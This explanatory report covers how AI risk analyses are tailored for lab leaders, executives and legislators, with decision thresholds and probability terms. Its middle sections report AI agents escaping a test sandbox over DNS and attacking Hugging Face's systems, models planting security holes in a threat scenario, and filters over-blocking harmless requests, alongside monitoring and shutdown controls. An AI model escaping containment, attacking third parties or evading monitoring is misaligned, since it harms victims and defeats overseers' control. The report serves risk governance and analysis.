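# Tailoring AI Risk Analysis to Different Decision-Makers Without Distorting It

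## AI risk analyses and the people who act on them

An AI risk analysis is a technical assessment of what could go wrong with an AI system, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how good the evidence is. Most analyses cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and most come from the companies that build those models. Some are as long as books. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in August 2026 that is 186 pages long, with about four pages of summarised findings near the front.

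People who act on an AI risk analysis seldom work from the whole document. A chief executive may get a memo, a company board a few slides, and a member of Congress a briefing that an aide has cut down from someone else's summary. At each step, a writer decides what to keep, what to put first and how to word it. Those choices make the analysis usable but can also make it misleading, and a reader who sees only the short version cannot easily tell whether it is.

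### What a risk analysis contains

An AI risk analysis usually begins with threat scenarios, which specialists also call threat models and which describe how a particular harm could come about. The August report covers three, which the blog commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developer intended. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic described the misalignment scenario as one in which a developer or government relies on AI models to write large amounts of critical code, and the models use that access to plant security holes or manipulate decisions. The models might do this by mistake, or because they pursue dangerous goals all the time or only in some situations.

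OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorts its scenarios into four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document from May 2026. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company counts a harm as severe enough to include if, for instance, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

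Analysts then run capability tests, which measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 1 September release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later.

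Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI checks whether a model slips past security restrictions, and that it replays records of real sessions with its programming assistant Codex to see how a new model would have acted. A finding that a model can break into a server calls for a different response than a finding that it tends to try, and a summary that merges the two obscures this difference.

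Analysts use the scenarios and tests to estimate likelihood and harm. Anthropic sets out its misalignment argument in eight numbered claims, most of which are stated in terms of likelihood. It considers undetected severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". In a later claim, it says that if such misalignment did exist, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Together, the two claims rely more on the problem being absent than on the company's ability to contain it. The single overall rating at the end of the argument does not show this.

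The analysis covers safeguards because the decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, restricting the files and networks it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If residual risk stays above the level OpenAI considers acceptable, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. If it falls below that level, staff record why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions are easy to cut from a summary, but decision-makers need them to know when to revisit the decision.

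A good analysis also covers the gaps in its own evidence. Anthropic names four for misalignment: its models might be better at covert action than it believes, dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow, models might recognise tests more often than the testers think, and some misalignment might appear only in circumstances nobody has tried. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in three of its four categories and is still developing a method for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

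Outside review narrows such gaps only as far as the reviewers' access allows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment. They say they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They could therefore test the reasoning freely, but they had to take the underlying experiments largely as Anthropic presented them. The public has slightly less to go on, because under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* Anthropic removes sensitive details, such as those about training methods and partner organisations, from even the longest version it publishes.

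### Tailoring and distortion

Tailoring means changing what an analysis includes, its order, its level of detail or its wording to suit one reader's decision. A tailored version distorts the full analysis if the differences between them would change the reader's choice or leave the reader with a materially false belief. Because readers face different choices, the same sentence can be harmless for one reader and distorting for another.

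In the September system card, for example, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A briefing writer with room for one line might write, "The developer rates the risk as low." That is enough for a manager comparing two coding assistants. But it omits the fact most relevant to a legislator deciding whether to make developers report incidents, which is that reports of incidents led a developer to change its assessment of its own models. Another writer might write, "The developer says the risk has gone up." The two labels can be read that way, but readers could conclude that new tests caught the model behaving worse, which is not the reason Anthropic gave.

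A summary can also make a precautionary judgment sound more alarming than it was. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A lab leader choosing safeguards can use the shorthand "the model has crossed the threshold," because the company applies the same safeguards whether the crossing is confirmed or just not ruled out. Legislators who read the same words in a briefing would probably think the model had demonstrated the capability.

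### Lab leaders, executives and legislators

Anyone who tailors an analysis has to know what the reader can do with it. Three kinds of reader matter most here. A lab leader is someone at an AI developer who decides whether to train, use internally, release or halt a model. An executive is a senior manager or board member of a company that buys, deploys, insures or invests in AI. "Legislator" here means an elected lawmaker and the staff who read and summarise for them. These readers' decision horizons, the periods over which they must act and will answer for the result, differ by orders of magnitude.

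| | Lab leaders | Executives | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can they decide? | Whether to train, use internally, release or halt a model | Whether to adopt a system, on what contract and insurance terms, and what to disclose | Which duties and thresholds to put into law, what to fund, whom to call to account |
| How soon? | Hours to months | Quarters to a few years | Years, with letters and hearings at shorter notice |
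| What do they already know? | The model, its safeguards and the company's own incidents | Their business, customers and liabilities; little about the model's training or testing | Law, budgets and constituents' worries; familiarity with AI varies widely |
| To whom do they answer? | The board, investors, regulators | Shareholders, customers, regulators | Voters |

Most experiments on how people understand and use statements of risk have recruited officials, analysts or members of the public. There is little evidence from lab leaders or company boards, so advice on writing for them is based largely on individual cases and inference from other groups.

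The best-documented cases involving lab leaders come from OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The policy dates from April 2025, and the company began rewriting it in August 2026.

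On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot during a search exercise that should have had no internet connection. It used DNS, the service that translates web names into numerical addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, which cites the company's own report, automated monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls, which now include a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

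The conditions for restarting training show what the people in charge wanted to know. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI intended to wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted a looser condition, that the company be confident of "additional safeguards". Under either condition, the useful analysis was a quick, narrow one of which route the agent took, whether engineers had closed it, and whether a stronger model might find another. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe over a decade would hardly have helped anyone decide when to restart.

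A brief answer can fail badly when events move this fast. The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed a July incident in which agents escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to a chronology compiled from OpenAI's disclosures by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, staff linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Around 700 agents later joined the attack. The advice of 27 June was a tailored risk analysis, reduced to a yes or no on whether to halt, and it was wrong. The public does not know how much evidence came with it or how far up the company it went.

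The board committee works more slowly. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, the committee also held models up by asking for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain welcomes the testimony but notes that neither the dates nor the reasons are public. It adds that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there is no public sign it has its own staff. Such readers depend heavily on what the company's employees choose to show them. The delays suggest that the members know this, and that an incomplete briefing can hold up a developer's model.

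Other companies have also committed to stop development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready, according to METR's comparison of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Leaders can still read similar evidence and choose differently. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should require structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would make judgements about whether to pause easier to inspect. Ideally the documents would be safety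 cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that operators in aviation and nuclear power already prepare.

Executives outside the AI developers leave a much thinner record. Boards rarely publish the papers on which they vote, and it is hard to name a public decision on adoption or insurance that demonstrably turned on a frontier risk analysis. The system card at least shows what such a decision would draw on. Imagine the head of security at a bank in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block some tasks in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to customers it has vetted. The bank must decide whether to buy the first or apply for the second. Several findings in the card bear directly on that choice:

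- Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access.
- Its filters will go on blocking some harmless requests, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than those of another Anthropic model, Opus 5.
- Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) of critical severity.

The rating for catastrophic misalignment is probably the card's most important finding for a lab leader, but it has little bearing on the bank's contract. It might matter more to an insurer that covers many companies running the same model, because one fault could produce many claims at once.

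Executives also have to make some decisions before any analysis is available. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's managers therefore could not have considered OpenAI's assessment when they made the disclosure.

The first two kinds of reader can overlap. OpenAI recently appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to its boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. A director in that position may read an analysis once as a supervisor of the developer and again as a buyer, with different decisions to make in each role.

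Legislators bring the widest range of concerns. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power with executives, academics and policy specialists. A news report that a participant's office has posted, Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), records what members raised:

- federal employees who put sensitive data into chatbots
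- pornographic images that use a real person's likeness
- military systems that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds
- the energy that AI consumes
- how a congressional district might attract AI companies

Many members also worried about the apparent ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into banks and government agencies. Representative Eli Crane asked whether the race to build AI might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," then recommended that the federal government seriously fund AI safety research.

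Judging by OpenAI's four categories, a frontier risk analysis clearly covers only the last two of those worries. The others belong to privacy, criminal law, defence and energy policy. Anyone who uses such an analysis to brief a group like this has to make clear which of the group's questions it does not address. Atkinson's exchange also shows how little room there is for an answer. He had perhaps two sentences to cover the likelihood of catastrophe and the state of the evidence, and he used one for each.

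Later that year, Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed, bipartisan briefing for September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Three other senators were negotiating a safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October, so oversight can move within weeks. Legislation takes longer to have any effect. California's governor signed two AI safety bills in 2026, but the models that prompted them will be several generations old by the dates the bills set. One sets a date of 1 January 2028 for independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other gives a state agency until 1 January 2029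 to set up a register of AI auditors.

### What the law requires developers to report

Until recently, AI developers could choose what to publish about risk. Two sets of rules now require the largest developers to report on it, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both.

The first is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the legislature passed in 2025 as Senate Bill 53. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report on each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send the office periodic summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. These summaries are themselves tailored documents, which the developer writes about itself for an official reader. At OpenAI, the US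 operating company is responsible for compliance.

The second is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its main documents are a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. Both go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public sees a summary of the framework. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible, and its board of directors oversees the risks. OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report if it has reason to think the basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a material change in capability. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a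 more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

Neither channel was designed for company boards or members of Congress. They can read the published documents, but the wording and level of detail suit a regulator who is checking compliance. There is also no federal equivalent to fill the gap. In August 2026 the White House shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with a handful of technology companies, but it had not made the details public by mid-September, as LaCasse noted.

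OpenAI's two policies also show how writing for a regulator can change a document's content. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The group Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down". The older policy commits OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches a critical capability, and the group finds no such commitment in the newer one. The older policy also provides for work with outside evaluators, while the newer one includes only a statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Models in internal use are covered by the older policy, but the newer one mostly covers released models.

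OpenAI acknowledges near the start of the newer document that its internal practices sometimes go beyond the law, so a careful reader can tell that the account is partial. But the two documents differ greatly in legal force. According to the campaign group, a breach of the Frontier Governance Framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under the California Act. A legislator briefed only on the Preparedness Framework could easily conclude that the law already requires OpenAI to halt development at a critical threshold, and might see no need to legislate for it.

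## Choosing which findings to report to whom

A legislator could make that mistake after reading a briefing that contained nothing false but left out one fact that bore directly on the vote. Every short version omits most of the analysis behind it, so its writer needs a rule for what to keep. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers one, which is to include a finding if it could change that reader's choice. The National Academies' *Communication*, a 2011 chapter of advice to US intelligence agencies, recommends the same logic wherever there are limits on how much analysts can produce and readers can absorb.

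### Selection by value of information

The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (2000) argues in *Need to Know* that telling every reader everything may have "little more practical value than saying nothing", because people with limited time cannot pick out what matters from a long list. He proposes that the analyst first work out which facts would most improve the choice of someone who knew nothing, then find out what the reader already knows, write up the most important missing facts, and check whether the reader has understood enough to decide.

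In 1993, Jon Merz, Fischhoff and colleagues studied which risks of a common operation should affect patients' decisions to have it. In carotid endarterectomy, surgeons scrape out an artery that leads to the brain. This lowers the risk of a stroke but can cause serious complications, and the researchers listed 13 that patients might want to hear about. They simulated a population of patients who would all have been right to have the operation if it carried no risk. The patients differed in physical condition and in how much they minded each outcome. For each complication, the researchers calculated how many patients should decide against the operation on learning how likely that complication was.

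The risk of death would lead 15% of the simulated patients to decline, the risk of a stroke during surgery 5%, and the risk of facial paralysis 3%. Each of the other ten complications would change the choice of at most 1.1%, the figure for heart attack, which many people would expect to rank near the top. A doctor with five minutes could therefore cover most of what matters by discussing three risks. The simulated patients weighed their options perfectly, so the percentages show which facts ought to matter, and real patients may react differently.

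The order can depend on what readers already know. Fischhoff points out that candidates for this operation have usually thought about death and stroke, so the doctor might spend most of the time on what facial paralysis is like. Similarly, a legislator may need an introduction to a company's safeguards before a finding about them makes sense, but the company's leader does not.

Where a finding appears also matters, because many readers stop early. Fischhoff describes a model of how much solvent people would inhale if they followed the labels on six paint strippers. One label protected users far better than the rest if they read only the first five items, but it had no advantage for users who read only the directions.

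In *Communicating About Analysis*, Fischhoff (2011) applies the method to intelligence work. He imagines an official considering tougher sanctions on another country. The most useful finding might concern the unity of the coalition enforcing them, the strength of the target's economy, or the chance that sanctions will rally people behind their government. An official who worries about civilians needs more on how sanctions would affect them, and on the alternatives. An analyst who overlooks that concern will never produce the relevant work, and one who wrongly assumes it may produce work that nobody needs. Once analysts know the decision, they can order the findings by how much each would improve it. They can end the briefing when the next finding would no longer help, or would take more time than it is worth.

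### The decision threshold

The same finding can justify a precaution for one reader but not another because their decision thresholds differ. A decision-maker's threshold for a precaution is the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth taking.

Suppose a precaution costs C, and the harm it guards against would cause a loss of L. If the harm has probability p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L. A precaution that removes a share r of the risk saves p × r × L on average. It is worth taking if that saving exceeds C, which happens when p is above

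**p\* = C / (r × L)**

The threshold for acting is lower when the precaution is cheap or effective, or when the possible loss is large. Weather researchers use a similar set-up. Rebecca Morss of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and her co-authors gave people scenarios in which protection against a flood or frost cost money and going unprotected risked a larger loss. They looked for the forecast probability at which people chose to act.

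The threshold also gives a way to measure the harm that a bad summary does:

**Cost of distortion = V(choice the full analysis supports) − V(choice the summary leads to)**

Here V is the expected value of a choice, judged on the full analysis in both cases. The loss is never negative, and it is zero if the summary leads to the same choice, however crude its wording. It measures only one of the two kinds of distortion, a changed choice. A summary can also leave a false belief that is harmless today but causes a bad decision next year, and the formula doesn't include that harm until someone applies it to the later decision.

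### An invented example with three readers

The figures in this example are invented. An analysis estimates the mean chance of a serious incident at 2% per developer per year, with a range of 0.2% to 10%. Three people read a version of it.

A lab leader is considering a delay that would cost $50 million and remove 80% of the risk of a $5 billion loss. An executive at a company that uses the lab's model can buy a $1 million safeguard that would remove 90% of the risk of a $20 million loss. A legislator is considering a reporting duty that would cost $10 million and prevent 5% of the losses from ten developers like that lab. Those losses would total $50 billion if all ten had an incident.

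| | Lab leader | Executive | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution (C) | $50 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Share of the risk removed (r) | 80% | 90% | 5% |
| Loss (L) | $5 billion | $20 million | $50 billion |
| Decision threshold (p\*) | 1.25% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Net value of the precaution at 2% | +$30 million | −$0.64 million | +$40 million |
| Cost of distortion if "low risk" is read as 0.5% | $30 million | none | none |
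| Cost of distortion if "up to 10%" is read as 10% | none | $0.64 million | none |

Based on the full analysis, the lab leader should delay, the executive should not buy the safeguard, and the legislator should support the duty. Suppose instead that a briefing contains only the words "low risk", and all three readers take this to mean about 0.5%. The lab leader cancels the delay because 0.5% is below 1.25%, and so gives up $30 million in expected value. The executive and the legislator make the same choices as before.

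A second briefing includes the phrase "up to 10%", which is true. If readers take 10% as the estimate, the lab leader and the legislator still choose correctly, but the executive buys a safeguard that costs $1 million and saves $0.36 million on average, a net loss of $0.64 million. That loss is much smaller than the lab's $30 million, but each mistake wastes roughly 60% of the precaution's cost.

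The lab leader needs the range most. The best estimate of 2% is only 1.6 times the threshold, and the true figure could plausibly lie on either side. The delay would waste $42 million if the chance were really 0.2%, but would be worth $350 million if it were 10%. The range shows whether more testing would be worth paying for first, although the choice between delaying and going ahead today depends only on the mean. Given this range and mean, knowing the true probability could be worth at most about $34 million for the lab leader's decision, $4 million for the legislator's and $0.15 million for the executive's.

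The legislator's report should focus on how effective the safeguard is. At a 2% risk, the duty is worth its cost if it prevents at least 1% of the losses. Analysts can test a model, but they can only guess how ten companies would behave under a law that does not yet exist, so the 5% estimate could easily be five times too high. The lab leader also needs to know how effective the safeguard is, because the delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least half the risk. The executive doesn't need this finding, because at a 2% risk even a perfect safeguard would cost more than it saved.

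Fischhoff describes a case in which the finding that mattered was about effectiveness. Researchers set out to improve the notices that tell people to boil their water when it contains *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that had killed about 100 people in a Milwaukee outbreak in the 1990s. When they modelled the whole system, they found that laboratory tests were so slow that an outbreak would probably have peaked before anyone found its source. Better notices could not protect the most vulnerable people, even if everyone obeyed them. It was more useful to tell whoever controlled the budget to pay for faster detection, or for bottled water for those at most risk.

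The executive doesn't need the exact figure, because the choice is the same at 1%, 2% or 4%. "Well below 5% on the best estimate" would be enough. Fischhoff cites a similar case from climate science. In 1995, Morgan and Keith interviewed experts with a wide range of views, and nearly all of them saw a significant chance of major warming. That was arguably enough for a policymaker to see how large a gamble the world was taking, despite the experts' disagreements about the details.

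A writer can leave out the numerical level of certainty only if someone has already decided how much certainty is enough. Food safety officials in Europe face this problem when they have to declare a product "safe" or "not safe". According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, assessors may give an unqualified answer if the level of certainty required to call a product safe has been defined. Otherwise, an assessor who writes "safe" has chosen that level for the reader.

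The threshold also depends on whose losses count. The lab leader in the example counts the full $5 billion, including harm to outsiders. If only $1 billion of that loss would fall on the company, and the lab leader ignored the rest, the threshold would rise to 6.25% and the delay would no longer look worthwhile. An analyst writing for a lab leader should therefore state whose losses are included.

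### How officials respond to evidence

The arithmetic depends on readers giving the right finding the right weight. Experiments suggest that officials respond to evidence, though often too little, and that a better layout can help.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, most of them in senior grades. Each read about six hypothetical programmes, such as one providing care for people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers randomly varied how many people each programme would reach, what it would achieve and how long the effects would last. The officials then chose the highest cost at which they would fund each programme, on a scale from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

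The elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, so a programme with ten times the impact seemed worth only about twice as much to them. An elasticity of 1 would have meant that they valued programmes in proportion to impact. The officials responded most to how long the effects lasted (0.58) and much less to the number of people reached (0.24).

Two aids raised the elasticity substantially. It rose by 0.26 when officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they saw a calculator that converted each possible budget into an annual cost per person helped. The calculator used only figures that the officials already had. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity without either aid was lower, at 0.21, and the two aids together had about twice the effect of either one.

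Some of the low sensitivity may reflect officials' preferences, since an official might value launching a new programme whatever its size. But preferences alone cannot explain why a calculator that added no new information changed the answers. The experiment is limited because only 13% of the 1,469 people invited took part and no real money was at stake. Toma and Bell also presented the key facts as plainly as they could, so officials may be less sensitive to impact in their ordinary work.

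Writers on AI risk should therefore do the multiplication for their readers. A legislator who learns that an incident has a 2% chance, that there are ten developers and that a duty would prevent 5% of losses may not combine the numbers. A statement such as "On these estimates, the duty would prevent about $50 million of losses a year and cost $10 million" is easier to use, and more useful still beside the same figures for an alternative, such as compulsory audits. The officials in the experiment were judging the benefits of ordinary programmes, so the effect may not be as large for rare catastrophes.

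Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also measured what elected leaders did. At a convention in Brazil, they invited a random group of mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained research showing that such letters work, and the mayors left with a printed summary. The full experiment covered 1,818 municipalities, and 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities were sending them, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

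This is unusually good evidence that a well-chosen finding can change policy. But the letters were cheap, simple and within a mayor's power to order, and few precautions against AI risk are all three. The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that tax collection mattered, although Hjort and colleagues found no increase in the use of financial incentives to pay, another common tax policy.

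In a separate experiment, the same team asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict the effect of a programme for young children. The officials could then give up prize-draw tickets to see the result of a real study, and were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36 on average. They gave up more tickets for large studies and changed their predictions more after reading them, though about a quarter of the officials did not change their predictions. It made no clear difference whether the study came from the United States or a developing country, although this might well affect how far the result applies to Brazil. Writers therefore cannot count on readers to ask whether a finding fits their situation. They need to state in the summary if a test used a different model or a different kind of customer from the reader's.

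Officials can also accept bad news. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List found that policymakers who had been too optimistic about a widely used programme adjusted their views when they learned that it did not work.

### Objections to selecting by decision

Analysts may misjudge a decision if they don't know, for example, what an incident would cost the company, which options the board has ruled out or what the executive fears most. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, Fischhoff tells decision-makers to assume that experts cannot guess these things and to explain their goals, options and beliefs. Fischhoff recommends that analysts who can get an interview start with an open question, ask the reader to expand on each point, and only then raise matters they expected to hear about. Written requests are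 a weaker substitute, because they can leave both sides with an illusion of understanding. People who used to hold the reader's job can help, but they may have their own agendas.

A writer who still does not know what an incident would cost the reader can state the break-even point and let the reader supply the figure. In the invented example, the sentence for the executive would be "At a 2% risk, this safeguard is worth buying if an incident would cost you more than about $56 million." The analyst's guess of $20 million no longer matters. An executive who knows the true figure is $80 million will make the right choice and may also correct the analyst.

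Most readers also have more than one decision to make. The executive who turns down the $1 million safeguard might next consider a backup system that costs $200,000 and removes half the risk. The threshold for that purchase is exactly 2%, so the second decision depends on the precise figure, which was irrelevant to the first. Writers can list the two or three decisions the reader is most likely to face and keep any finding that could change one of them.

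That test does not work for readers who have no specific decision in view, as is probably common among legislators early in a session. Fischhoff calls what they need "nice-to-know" information, and suggests selecting it by asking which factors would most change the outcomes the reader cares about. A legislator with no bill to vote on might get an explanation of how an incident could unfold and which two or three developments would make it much more likely, so that they can recognise when a decision is needed.

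Pricing the loss is harder, because the formula requires a figure for L and many people would refuse to put one on human extinction. If L is vast enough, the threshold falls almost to zero and every precaution seems worthwhile, even a useless one with a tiny estimated effect. If the analyst leaves the loss out because it has no price, that amounts to valuing it at zero. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk without pricing lives, using one test for deaths and serious injuries and a separate one for property damage.

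Writers can also use the formula in reverse. Suppose a $50 million delay would reduce a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe by a tenth. Refusing the delay on grounds of cost makes sense only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth less than $5 trillion. A lab leader can accept or reject that implication without first naming a price for human life. Alternatively, the people accountable for the risk can set a maximum acceptable probability, and the analyst can report whether the estimate exceeds it and how much each precaution would lower it. Both approaches require a reliable estimate. With probabilities this small, an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the answer, so decision-makers need the evidence for the estimate as much as the estimate itself.

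The last objection is that whoever selects the findings influences the decision. An analyst who wants a delay can find a respectable reason to omit findings that count against it. Even honest selection can backfire. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report for the European Food Safety Authority, warns that people reject facts they believe someone has filtered to manipulate the audience. It adds that leaving out what people want to know weakens the effect of everything else. These problems matter especially in AI, where the company that builds a model usually also writes the analysis.

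### A fixed core for every reader

The best protection is to limit what the writer may select. Every version would carry the same short core, and the writer would tailor only what comes after it. Most of the core items below adapt what the National Academies committee wants intelligence analysts to communicate. The fourth and sixth are additions, included because AI developers assess their own safeguards.

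- the event in question, defined closely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened
- the best estimate of its probability, with the range
- the main reasons for the estimate, and the largest gaps in the evidence
- how far existing safeguards reduce the risk, and who tested them
- the assumptions, and the changes that should prompt a new analysis
- what this version leaves out, and where to find the full analysis

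The core gives some readers more than their present decision requires. The executive gets a range that will not affect the purchase, but seeing the mean beside it makes it harder to mistake "up to 10%" for the estimate. If the reader's decision changes, or the analyst misjudged it, the report already contains the most important facts. Readers can also compare their reports, and if a legislator and a lab leader receive different estimates of the same risk, either can ask why.

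Someone still has to choose what goes into the core, so having a core does not remove the analyst's power. Fixing the list of items before the results are in helps, because nobody knows yet which choice the results will favour. Access to the full analysis also helps, even if few people use it. Fischhoff notes that firms may behave differently when they know outsiders can look.

In the invented example, the core would fit on half a page, and each reader would need only a few more lines. The lab leader would read that the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least half the risk, and that a test able to narrow the range could be worth millions of dollars. The executive would get the $56 million break-even point. The legislator would read that the duty pays for itself if it prevents at least 1% of losses, and that the 5% estimate is the weakest number in the analysis.

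## Stating how likely something is

That half-page core includes a best estimate of the probability, in words or numbers. In the invented example, the estimate could read "A serious incident is very unlikely" or "There is a 2% chance of a serious incident." Words are quick to write and easy to read, but two people can take the same word to mean very different things. Numbers avoid that ambiguity but can make a rough judgment look like a measurement. Intelligence agencies compromise by using a short list of approved terms, each with a range of percentages.

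### A fixed list of terms

The idea goes back to Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that prepared National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the US agencies' joint written assessments. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that an NIE of March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Readers had misunderstood the phrase, and the board members had not noticed that they disagreed about the odds.

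Kent and a colleague drew up a table to prevent this. They first tried to attach odds to 11 phrases, but the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. Their second version started from the odds and had five levels: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Many colleagues laughed at the table or ignored it, and Kent gave up on making it compulsory. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey from the same period that found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

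US intelligence agencies now have a compulsory list. It appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all of them. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
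| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets, and any report that mixes them must carry a disclaimer. Analysts also must not put a likelihood in the same sentence as a confidence level, which describes the strength of the evidence.

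The list works better for ordinary political forecasts than for rare disasters. The 2% estimate in the invented example counts as "almost no chance". The executive, whose decision threshold is 5.6%, could make the right choice from that term alone, but the lab leader could not, because the lab's threshold of 1.25% falls within the term's range. The list has no term for a probability below 1%, so a writer using it cannot distinguish a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe from a 1-in-20,000 chance.

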